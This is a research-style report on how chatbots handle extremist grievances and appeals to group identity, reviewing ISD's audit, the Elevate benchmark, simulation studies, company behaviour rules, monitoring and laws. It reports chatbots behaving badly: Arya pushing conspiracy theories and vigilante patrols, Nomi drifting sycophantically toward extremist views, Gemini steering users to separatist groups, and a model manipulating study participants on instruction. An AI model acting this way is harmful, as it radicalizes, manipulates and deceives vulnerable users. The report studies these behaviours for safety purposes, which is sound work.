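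Claude was the only chatbot that ISD credited with consistently calming conversations down. It pointed out where a line of thought was leading, suggested constructive steps and encouraged the user to talk to people they trusted. ISD's analysts based this judgment on their reading of the conversations. The scores alone can't show it, because Claude's started too close to the bottom of the scale to fall much. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a separate audit of requests for help planning attacks, in which Claude discouraged violence in 76% of cases, compared with an average of 12% across all the chatbots.

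A chatbot that responds well to extremist grievances may still handle other risks badly. Grok had one of the lowest (best) scores in ISD's audit, but in tests by Singh and colleagues, Grok models were among the most encouraging towards users who became attached to them.

### Arya

Arya's replies followed a White Christian nationalist line on all three subjects. They often introduced conspiracy theories that the analyst had not mentioned, for example blaming feminism on Jewish influence. In the priming phase, 96.7% of Arya's replies to the curious user encouraged or escalated extremist ideas, compared with 60% of its replies to the user who already held them. ISD suggests that a user who already holds extreme views leaves less room for escalation, so Arya more often simply agreed.

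ISD's finding that none of the chatbots encouraged violence, and that even Arya argued strongly for legal methods, is true only in a narrow sense. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* quotes Arya telling a user worried about migrant crime, "Arm your household now." Arya also recommended "a patrol group of trusted White men". ISD labelled 26 of Arya's replies as paramilitarism, which it defines as encouraging people to prepare for warfare or to form vigilante groups.

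ISD attributes Arya's replies to Gab's design because the chatbot behaved so similarly whatever the subject. This is reasonable, but conversations alone can't show whether Gab used a system prompt, further training or both. Hu and colleagues earlier found that training on partisan posts can greatly increase a model's hostility toward outgroups. Arya was also the only fringe chatbot in the audit, so its scores can't show how other fringe chatbots would behave.

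Arya gave higher-risk replies 27 times as often as the mainstream chatbots did, but the mainstream chatbots would still produce more of these replies in total if people sent them more than 27 times as many messages like these. Gab has made Arya easier to find. Its app reached Apple's and Google's stores in February 2026, although both companies had banned Gab's social media app in 2017.

### Rising risk during conversations

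The mainstream chatbots' average risk score rose from 1.6 in the first reply to 2.1 in the tenth. Nomi's score rose by 1.5 points and Replika's by 0.8, together accounting for about half of the overall increase. DeepSeek's started at 1.1 and rose by 0.5. The scores for ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok rose by 0.3 or less, and Claude's did not change. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that in one conversation about feminism, Nomi went from defending it to saying, "I will no longer defend feminism."

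ISD offers two explanations. A chatbot's early caution may influence its replies less as the conversation gets longer, or the chatbot may give in to the user's evident preferences, which would be a form of sycophancy.

The analysts' questions may also have contributed. ISD asked them to press harder wherever a chatbot validated harmful ideas or reasoned inconsistently, so a chatbot that did either in its third reply could face a tougher fourth question. Real users might do the same, but the later scores still partly reflect what the analysts asked. Auditors could check this by putting the tenth question to a chatbot in a new conversation. If the reply is safe there but risky after nine earlier exchanges, those exchanges probably caused the risky one.

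*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) simulated 810 conversations about mental health, and concerning behaviour again increased with the number of turns. However, one group of conversations recovered after an early rise in risk, so deterioration isn't inevitable.

ISD was also troubled that the chatbots did not become safer as the user moved closer to action. Mainstream chatbots averaged 1.8 in the priming phase, 1.6 in reinforcement and 1.7 in behavioural escalation. The two kinds of active intervention made up 53% to 57% of replies in every phase, but the share that included resources or detailed guidance fell from 45.1% in priming to 35.6% in behavioural escalation, so a farmer considering arson would be less likely to get practical help than one who had just started to suspect a plot.

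The flat average is harder to interpret. More extreme questions give a chatbot more chances to go wrong, so stronger resistance could have offset the greater risk. To test this, auditors would need to have people rate the risk of simply agreeing with each question, then measure how far each reply's risk fell below that rating.

### How the replies dealt with "us" and "them"

ISD did not separately count replies that divided people into "us" and "them". Replies that partly accept "us-vs-them logic" score 3 on ISD's risk scale, which is below the higher-risk threshold. A chatbot could therefore tell the farmer "They've never understood people like us" in several replies without adding to the 54. Across all ten chatbots, 13.1% of replies scored 3, but that figure also includes replies that were only ambiguous.

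ISD labeled higher-risk replies "recruitment" if they sent users to extremist or fringe groups or encouraged them to start their own, and "separatism" if they encouraged users to withdraw from the people they resented or build a parallel society. The table includes counts for some of these labels, and one reply could have several.

| Label | Mainstream chatbots | Arya |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theory | 17 | 104 |
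| Political action | 17 | 51 |
| Recruitment | 9 | 45 |
| Separatism | 8 | 20 |
| Framing a threat as urgent and existential | 8 | 24 |
| Dehumanizing the other group | 1 | 13 |

ISD describes conspiracy theories as the most common harm, but this is mainly because of Arya's replies. In the mainstream chatbots' replies, conspiracy theories were no more common than calls for political action. Most of those calls were legal, and some might have been harmless in a different conversation.

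Most of the replies from mainstream chatbots that pointed users towards a group came up in conversations about misogyny. Some encouraged men to build separate societies, or recommended the influencer Andrew Tate or Men Going Their Own Way, a movement that ISD considers harmful. Gemini, a general assistant, gave five of the nine recruitment replies and six of the eight separatist ones, more than all the companion chatbots combined. These numbers are small enough that a few bad conversations could have produced them, but they suggest that a chatbot can direct someone to a group without acting as a friend.

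By contrast, eight of Nomi's replies presented a threat as urgent and existential, the kind of message Brewer links most closely to hostility. Arya did both at once, with a patrol of "trusted White men" that had a defined membership, an enemy and a task.

The opening questions already named an out-group, though, so the audit mainly tested whether a chatbot accepts a division between "us" and "them" that the user has drawn. To learn how often chatbots introduce that division themselves, auditors would have to start with a grievance that blames nobody, such as "I'm going to lose the farm", and see whether the chatbot names a culprit.

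### The Elevate benchmark

Many grievances are legitimate, and a chatbot that treated every angry user as a potential extremist would do badly in ordinary use. ISD's audit can't detect this fault, because all of its users were extremists or asked leading questions about a group. The Christchurch Call Foundation grew out of the international response to the murder of 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. When it built a test called Elevate, it had to decide how to distinguish legitimate grievances from extremist ones.

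Elevate covers 11 chatbots. Mackenzie Rice, an adviser to the foundation, explained the test's design to Jankowicz (2026) in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* In "exploration" scenarios, the user mainly wants information, and the chatbot has to recognize when to refuse or give only part of an answer. In "expression" scenarios, the user mainly airs a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making the user's ideology more extreme. It makes sense to test these situations separately because refusing may be the right response to someone looking for extremist material but a poor one to someone who feels humiliated.

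The baseline criterion rules out both endorsing extremist ideas and introducing them unprompted. In the farmer's case, a chatbot would fail by agreeing that officials are the enemy or by bringing up an enemy the farmer had never thought of.

Windeler and Rice describe the test in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* Its developers base the opening messages on public evidence about extremists. A panel of experts, including people who help others leave violent movements, then checks that the messages are realistic. A simulated user talks with each chatbot over several turns, and judges assess the conversation against a set of rules. The developers planned to use both human and AI judges, with the experts as the standard.

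A chatbot fails a scenario if most of the judges vote that it failed. Rice told Jankowicz that the foundation did not require unanimity because people disagree about what counts as harm so early in radicalization. A majority vote can hide that disagreement. With five judges, for example, a three-to-two failure would be recorded the same way as a unanimous one. Publishing the votes would let developers distinguish contested failures from obvious ones.

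The share of conversations that contain a higher-risk reply can also differ greatly from the share of replies that are higher-risk. ISD found 54 higher-risk mainstream replies across 162 conversations. Depending on how they were distributed, between 10 and 50 of those conversations contained at least one. A rate of one in 30 replies could therefore mean anything from about one conversation in 16 to almost one in three. For a user who has only one such conversation, the rate per conversation matters more than the rate per reply.

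### Radicalizing a simulated person

Researchers can also replace the user with an AI system and try to radicalize it. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. One copy of the model played a person, using details such as age, religion and political views from a real respondent to an American survey. Another copy tried to make that character's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns. The researchers created 3,309 characters this way.

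The researchers compared two approaches. In "resonance", the influencer reinforced a belief that mattered to the character. In "persuasion", it promoted one that the character considered unimportant, such as the idea that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. In control conversations, the influencer discussed the same beliefs neutrally.

Every five turns, the character answered questions about how important the belief was, how warmly it felt towards supporters and opponents, and how much money and time it would commit. It also said whether it would support a violent protest or go to war for the belief. Both approaches raised all these measures above the controls, and resonance raised them more. Resonance also affected related beliefs, but unrelated ones changed much less.

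The researchers tried eight versions of resonance, including flattery, emotional support and a version with no set tactic, and none was best on every measure. Criticizing the belief's opponents, which comes closest to setting "us" against "them", produced the strongest commitments, both of time and to violence, but it widened the gap in warmth between supporters and opponents less than other tactics did. Seckin and colleagues traced this to a few conversations in which one of the models confused supporters with opponents, and the influencer sometimes attacked the belief it was supposed to promote. Without those conversations, the gap was about the same as with other tactics.

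These results are not evidence about people, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, one of the important beliefs was that retirement enhances quality of life. A language model may give a higher number when asked whether it would go to war for that belief, but it can't go to war or lose anything by saying yes. The characters sometimes pointed out that they were AI systems with no money or time to spend. Changing the wording of the question about war also changed the results.

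The simulated characters also had no record of answering the questionnaires, because the researchers removed each one from the conversation before it continued. A person who had just told a researcher that they might support violence would remember saying it, and might become more careful or more committed as a result.

The advantage of reinforcing existing beliefs resembles a result from the petition experiments, where existing supporters supplied most of the extra signatures. But signing a petition is very different from committing violence, and the simulation adds little to the petition evidence. The simulation is more informative about personal AI agents that act for someone. If an agent imitates the farmer's views and can spend the farmer's money, another AI system might be able to exploit those views to get the money.

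### Linking replies to their effects

A risk score is an expert's judgment about how a reply might affect someone, and a reply scored 4 might repel one user and delight another. ISD's analysts were not lonely or angry, and they knew the conversation would end after ten exchanges. ISD acknowledges that little data connects conversations on extremist topics with real-world action.

Who uses a chatbot also affects how much harm its replies can do. Many people who choose Arya may already agree with the views it expresses, so its replies might change their beliefs less than a milder reply from ChatGPT would change those of undecided users. But people who already agree may be easier to move to action. An audit can't settle this because it tests every chatbot with the same kind of user.

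Assigning vulnerable people to a chatbot like Arya would be unethical. Researchers could more safely recruit people with an everyday grievance, such as a dispute over a planning decision, and randomly assign them to a chatbot that sympathizes but challenges blame, one that only listens, or no chatbot. They could then measure how warmly participants felt towards officials and their own side, and check again some months later.

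Such a study could also show whether replies that score well drive users away, which audits don't measure. A real farmer might feel lectured by a reply with the best possible score, close the app and look for a chatbot that agreed.

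## Safeguards in design, monitoring and law

A safeguard works only if it interrupts the mechanism that causes the harm. A label identifying a chatbot as AI may stop the dairy farmer from mistaking it for another farmer, but it won't help a lonely user who is attached to a companion despite knowing it is a program. The table pairs each mechanism with a safeguard that could interrupt it.

| Mechanism | Safeguard | Main weakness |
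|---|---|---|
| The chatbot claims to belong to the user's group | A ban on invented membership and invented shared experiences | An openly artificial chatbot can still misreport what the group thinks |
| It misreports the group's views | Evidence, such as a poll, for claims about what members think | Small groups rarely have good polls |
| Many accounts simulate a group | Detection of linked accounts by the platform | Operators can change how the accounts write |
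| Constant agreement makes it feel like the best friend available | Less sycophancy, and encouragement of human ties | Many users prefer the chatbot that agrees |
| It keeps building on its own bad reply | A check that disregards its earlier replies | The check may miss context it needs |
| It urges supporters to act | Disclosure of who wants the action | Supporters may be glad to act anyway |
| It feeds an extremist grievance | Sympathy for the loss, a challenge to the blame and a referral to human help | The user can switch to another chatbot |

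### Company rules on membership, manipulation and dependence

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), rules out creating false impressions of the chatbot or the world. A business that builds on Claude may give it a persona with another name and personality, but may not have the persona claim to be human when a user sincerely asks, or give users false information that could deceive them. The persona could say "Many dairy farmers are worried about this" if that were true, but "I milk cows too" would break the rule against false information.

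The honesty rules make an exception for role-play that the user has asked for, because both sides know the statements aren't sincere. That makes sense for an evening's game, but it is less clear how the exception applies to a companion persona that a user has talked to every night for a year and has partly come to believe in.

Askell and colleagues also forbid "persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". These presumably include ingroup bias, so the rule would cover a chatbot that says "people like us" to win trust it hasn't earned. The chatbot could still explain how a fertilizer limit affects dairy farms, since emotional appeals are acceptable when they are accurate and relevant.

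The same document tells Claude not to foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this isn't in the person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the user having other sources of support.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI (2025) wrote for its own models, is stricter on this point. It prohibits any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions", and neither users nor outside developers can switch the rule off. In one of its examples of a bad reply, the assistant sets the user and the AI against everyone else by telling a user with romantic feelings, "I see you like they never could."

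OpenAI bars its models from producing content designed to manipulate "the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". Prohibited examples include a letter aimed at 32-year-old Black men and posts that play on young Britons' economic worries. The rule applies even when users ask for content aimed at themselves. If a 41-year-old father asks the chatbot to change his mind about a candidate, it should give him general arguments and information relevant to his interests. Otherwise, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

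This rule restricts tailoring, which added little to persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg, Argyle and others. It allows a persuasive speech for a broad audience, and fact-filled replies worked best in those experiments. The rule is therefore more useful for stopping people from stirring up a particular group's fears than for limiting how persuasive a chatbot can be.

Models don't always follow these documents, as both companies acknowledge. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against their developers' published rules, using 2,360 prompts, and found consistent discrepancies. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied 79% of the time on average, but less often with the rule against political manipulation. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of current compliance, but they do show why published rules need outside testing.

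### Testing for manipulation

Google DeepMind researchers tried to measure manipulation directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They had 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India talk with a model about public policy, finance or health. The model used manipulative tactics when instructed to, and it changed some participants' beliefs and behaviour. Results differed by topic and country, so a company can't assume that a chatbot tested on British investors will affect Indian patients in the same way.

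The researchers also found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. An auditor who counts how often a chatbot says "they don't care about people like us" would therefore not learn how much it influences anyone. Similarly, in the petition experiments, the versions that changed opinions most did not gain more signatures. A test for group appeals would need to measure the outcome of interest in real people, such as their warmth toward officials or willingness to join a protest.

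### Less agreement and better recovery

Reducing sycophancy is harder than banning false claims because users often like agreement. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between three chatbots, more than half chose the one that agreed with them. A company that trains a chatbot to challenge users may lose some of those users to a competitor.

OpenAI states in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it intends to optimize replies for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Outsiders can't check this from conversations alone, and would need to see what the company rewards in training and which numbers its managers track. ISD wants the British government to make companies disclose the behavioural objectives of their chatbots, and calls for more openness about system prompts and memory. These disclosures would also help investigators trace where a chatbot's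 talk of "us" and "them" comes from.

A chatbot also has to be able to recover from a bad reply. In the delusional conversations that Mehta and colleagues studied, the chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest accumulated influence on what it wrote later. In its audit, ISD similarly found that a chatbot that had settled into one type of reply tended to stay with it. OpenAI addresses the problem in principle in its Model Spec, which tells the model not to let its own previous messages change how it interprets higher-level rules.

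A second model could enforce this by checking the user's latest message and the draft reply without the persona or the earlier replies. If the farmer's chatbot has been agreeing for an hour that officials are wiping out family farms, the second model would receive only the new accusation and a draft that endorses it. But some drafts are harmful only because of what came before. "You should go ahead" can be a harmless reply, but it is dangerous when the user has spent an hour describing a planned arson. The second model might therefore also need a neutral summary of what the user has said.

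Both companies ask in their documents for chatbots to encourage human ties, but whether this is harmless depends on who those people are. If a chatbot advises a lonely farmer to talk to "someone you trust", the farmer may turn to their only friends, who treat saboteurs as heroes. It would be better to suggest a sister, a doctor or a farm-support charity. The chatbot could also ask whom the user has in mind before it recommends calling them.

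### Conversations meant to change minds

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can weaken harmful beliefs comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell on average by about 20% of its starting level, and the drop lasted at least two months.

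The method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and others had GPT-4o argue for or against theories that people were unsure about, and it raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Neither study measured whether people felt more or less attached to a group of believers, and a person could give up a claim about vaccines while staying loyal to the friends who taught it to them.

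These participants were also paid volunteers who reported their own beliefs. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to real prevention work. With the agreement of moderators on seven large Reddit forums, they invited people to talk to a chatbot without pay. Moderators had removed comments by these people that software had rated as toxic, for instance because of insults or threats. Of those contacted, 893 (12%) agreed. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a control group that had no conversation.

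The first wave tested three chatbots. One explained why the comment was inappropriate, another used stories, and the third appealed to the forum's norms. Many people found them condescending, so the researchers gave the second wave a more casual tone and broader questions. One of the new chatbots asked what makes an online conversation productive, and the other asked people about something they had done online and weren't proud of.

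| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to take part | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |
| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Clear change in later behaviour | None | None |

One participant told the chatbot about growing up believing that "if you're not pushing back, you're losing", and others promised to spread less toxicity. But in the four weeks after their comments were removed, people who had talked to a chatbot did not differ detectably from the control group in how toxic their comments were, how much they posted or how often moderators removed their comments. In the second wave, they were also no less likely to have their accounts suspended.

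Foote and colleagues suggest that the people who had good conversations may rarely have posted anything toxic before, which would leave little to improve. People with a more toxic history did have more hostile conversations. Participants may also have told the chatbot what they thought was expected, or meant what they said but failed to follow through. Most conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side, and the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A better model might do more, but the result is a reason not to judge a prevention chatbot by how moving its transcripts are.

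The failure of the appeal to norms is the finding most relevant to group identity. It may have failed because Reddit users did not identify with the forum. Even if they did, a chatbot sent by moderators might have seemed more like a rule enforcer than a fellow member. A real member making the same point might have had more success. Foote and colleagues cite field experiments in which human canvassers lastingly reduced prejudice by exchanging personal stories without judging people, but a chatbot has no personal story to exchange.

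None of this tests chatbots on people who are moving toward violence, a use that *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026) describes as largely untested. In workshops and interviews, practitioners in preventing and countering violent extremism (P/CVE) agreed that a chatbot should help users reach a human and should not replace one. They feared that users who believed they were talking to a person, and discovered too late that it was an AI, might never ask for help again.

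### Who decides which identities to weaken

A chatbot that can loosen someone's tie to a violent movement could also loosen ties to a church, a union or a nation, so someone has to decide which ties it may try to loosen. The practitioners Blasiak consulted had no agreed values or procedures for a chatbot to follow. Even within Germany, they described far-right scenes that varied considerably by region. Some also worried that chatbots built mainly on data and norms from rich Western countries would impose those norms elsewhere.

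Under OpenAI's rules, its models must not praise or aid extremist agendas that promote violence, and should steer vulnerable users away from them without lecturing. This rule is easier to defend than one based on how extreme a belief is, because people of very different politics can agree that a chatbot shouldn't help someone commit violence. But it doesn't settle many cases. For example, a movement that urges men to cut women out of their lives may do its members a lot of harm without ever calling for violence.

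A good rule would separate disagreement from covert attempts to change someone's loyalties. The farmer's chatbot should be allowed to point out that officials did not invent the pollution figures, or that burning down an office would kill people, but it should not secretly steer the farmer toward feeling less like a farmer. Even a chatbot that promotes a dual identity to reduce prejudice is meant to change how people see themselves, and they should know that before they agree to talk to it.

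Another reason for restraint, according to Askell and colleagues, is that one model talks to an enormous number of people. A vicar who nudges parishioners toward a wider sense of "us" competes with other vicars, relatives and newspapers. If one company's model nudges everyone the same way, it could make a whole society's views more uniform, even if each nudge is kind.

### Screening users for risk

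Companies could also look for dangerous users instead of changing what the chatbot writes, but this is difficult because very few users are dangerous. Suppose a service has 10 million users, 100 of whom are at real risk of committing violence, and a test that flags 99% of people who are at risk and clears 99% of people who aren't. The test would flag about 99 people who are at risk and about 100,000 who aren't.

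The test flags 99 of the 100 dangerous users. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 100,000 people. The share of flagged users who are at real risk is therefore

99 ÷ (99 + 99,999) ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flagged person, the reviews would take almost 17,000 hours, and the reviewers would have to read about 1,000 people's private conversations to find each dangerous user.

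No real test is likely to be this good. Blasiak reports that software for identifying people at risk produces many false positives, has few behavioural signals to work with and mostly classifies posts rather than people. Someone who writes "I could burn that office down" may be planning arson, writing a novel or venting frustration.

A larger share of flags would be correct if a company tested only users who had already done something alarming. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 users have described a specific attack and 50 of them are at real risk. The same test would flag about 50 dangerous users and 100 others, so one flag in three would be correct. The company would miss any dangerous users who never described an attack, but human reviewers could handle the flagged cases.

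### Reporting to the police

The shooting in Tumbler Ridge made this choice urgent because OpenAI had banned the attacker's account without telling the police. ISD points out that the ban didn't stop the attacker from using other chatbots and that nobody used the opportunity to intervene. It wants the law to define when companies must or may contact the authorities, and suggests a threshold of "credible and imminent risk of serious harm". It would base the details on the rules for when doctors and therapists may break confidentiality, and would limit how much data companies pass on.

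A threshold this narrow would avoid sending the police 100,000 names. It might also have missed the case that prompted it, because a threat made months before an attack may not look imminent. Jaswant Singh Chail's messages on Christmas Eve, when he said he would die the next day, would have come closer to meeting the threshold. A lower threshold would identify more people at the planning stage, but it would also lead to reports on many more who were only angry.

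The penalties in a reporting law matter as much as its wording. If the law punishes companies for failing to report but not for reporting harmless people, their lawyers will advise them to report whenever in doubt. Police would then have to find the few serious cases among many weak ones, and some harmless users would get a frightening police visit.

When a case falls below the threshold for a police report, a mistaken response can do much less harm. Offering a helpline to 1,000 people to reach one who needs it may be worthwhile, but sending armed officers to 1,000 homes would not be. For these cases, ISD recommends that companies have ways to calm a conversation, refer users to support or pass a case to trained staff, with written criteria and records of each decision.

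Companies could also share warnings, so that a user banned by one service can't simply move to another. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) recommends channels for AI labs, social media platforms and researchers to exchange signals about extremist use. Companies that learn of a pattern, such as a movement's new coded phrase, can update their tests. Sharing patterns is safer than sharing names, because a wrongly flagged name could lead several services to act against an innocent person.

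Czerwinsky and Macdonald also criticise safety tests that treat all violent extremism as one category, since jihadists, violent misogynists and the far right use AI differently. General filters miss much extremist AI content because it contains no obvious slogan or call to attack. More specific tests could reduce both missed cases and false alarms, though they need constant updating as groups change their language.

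### Monitoring the chatbot instead

A company can avoid much of the base-rate problem by checking the chatbot's replies. In ISD's audit, about one in 30 mainstream replies was higher-risk, or about 100 in 3,000. A test that was 99% accurate on both higher-risk and other replies would catch 99 of those 100 and wrongly flag 29 of the other 2,900, so about three-quarters of its flags would be right.

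Harmful replies would be much rarer in ordinary use, because every conversation in the audit was about an extremist theme. But a false alarm here only leads to a rewritten reply, and nobody has to label the user dangerous. ISD recommends that companies regularly review anonymized samples of real conversations to see whether replies get worse over time. This could reveal that a new version of a model had started using "they" for officials, without identifying the farmers who received those replies.

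Even anonymous monitoring reduces privacy. People tell chatbots things they haven't told their families, and a conversation that names a village and mentions a recent bankruptcy can identify someone even if their name is removed. The users who most need to talk may stop if they think someone is reading their conversations.

### What the laws cover

Company rules bind only the companies that adopt them, and Gab has no reason to copy OpenAI's. Laws cover more companies, but most were written to address deception, child safety or self-harm.

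| Law or proposal | Main subject | Does it cover group identity? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation that causes significant harm | Only indirectly |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | No |
| EU rules on political advertising | Use of personal data to target voters | Yes, for some identities |
| California's SB 243 | Disclosure, self-harm and minors | No |
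| New York's companion law | Disclosure and self-harm | No |
| China's draft rules of December 2025 | Dependence, isolation and prohibited content | Partly |
| UK Online Safety Act | Mainly content that users share with one another | Partly, but most standalone chatbots fall outside it |

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour of a person or a group of persons". The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers effects on groups as well as individuals, but does not mention appeals to belonging.

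An AI system posing as a farmer that persuaded real farmers to commit arson might well meet these conditions. If it only lowered their warmth toward officials by three points, it would not, because nobody could show significant harm. The word "purposefully" also makes the ban harder to apply to "us and them" language that a model picked up by accident in training.

The same article bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The Act's introductory text gives ethnic and religious minorities as examples of people in such a situation. The law therefore covers some group identities, but as vulnerabilities. It offers little protection to a member of a comfortable majority whom a chatbot is turning against a minority.

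Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This would expose a chatbot posing as a human farmer, but it doesn't stop a chatbot that admits to being AI from claiming to speak for farmers, as Kim and colleagues' chatbots did for the parties.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, comes closest to regulating group identity. Online advertisers may use personal data to target political messages only if they collected it directly from the person and got explicit consent for that purpose. Even with consent, they may not build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or trade union membership, so they could not target Catholics or union members this way. The list of sensitive data does not include occupations such as dairy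 farming. The regulation also covers only advertising, so an unsponsored chatbot answer that mentions a user's religion in response to a question about an election probably falls outside it.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot partly as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This describes the mechanism of belonging quite well and, as ISD recommends, depends on what a system can do rather than how a company markets it. The law's duties are narrower than its definition. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

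New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Operators must also tell users of any age that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. A companion could meet both requirements and still repeatedly tell an adult user that only people who talk to AI really understand the world.

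In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would bar providers of human-like AI services from designing them to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. The rules would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and ban content that harms national unity between ethnic groups or promotes illegal religious activity. These content bans concern group identity, but they let the state decide which loyalties are acceptable. A chatbot that helped members of a minority take pride in their history could be judged to violate them.

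Britain's Online Safety Act deals mainly with services where users share content with each other, and ISD reports that standalone chatbots often fall outside it. In 2026, the government declined to support amendments to create specific duties for chatbots, and was looking instead at ways to bring them under the existing Act. ISD wants any extension to cover harm that builds up over a long conversation, because a regulator who looks at one message at a time could miss it. It also wants independent audits and clearer rules on who is liable when a developer, an app company and an app store all contributed to the harm.

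### Free expression and personal choice

A law against appeals to group identity would restrict much of ordinary politics. Unions tell workers to stand together, churches call members brothers and sisters, and farmers' organizations tell farmers that a rule will hurt them. If a farmers' union sets up a chatbot that openly does the same, it is hard to see why the law should stop it. In the United States, a ban based on the content of political messages would also face a serious First Amendment challenge.

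Rules against deception have a better chance because they don't restrict the message. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to influence someone's vote while intentionally misleading them about whether it is artificial. A similar rule could ban chatbots from falsely claiming to belong to a group. The union's chatbot could still say that farmers should oppose the limit, but a lobbying firm's chatbot could not claim to be a farmer with forty cows.

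Limits on attachment raise a different objection, since adults may decide for themselves whom or what to love. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI have heard the case against their relationships many times and still want them. Askell and colleagues use the test of whether a person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance, which respects that choice better than a fixed limit on hours. But the test is hard to apply because the chatbot can influence the person's reflection. For example, a user might ask a companion they love whether they depend on it too much, and its answer wouldn't be neutral.

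Safeguards can also hurt users who are already attached to an AI companion. If a company suddenly makes the companion less warm to prevent dependence, it may distress these users and set off protests like those over GPT-4o. The company could reduce this distress by announcing the change in advance, explaining the reason and letting users keep their old conversations.
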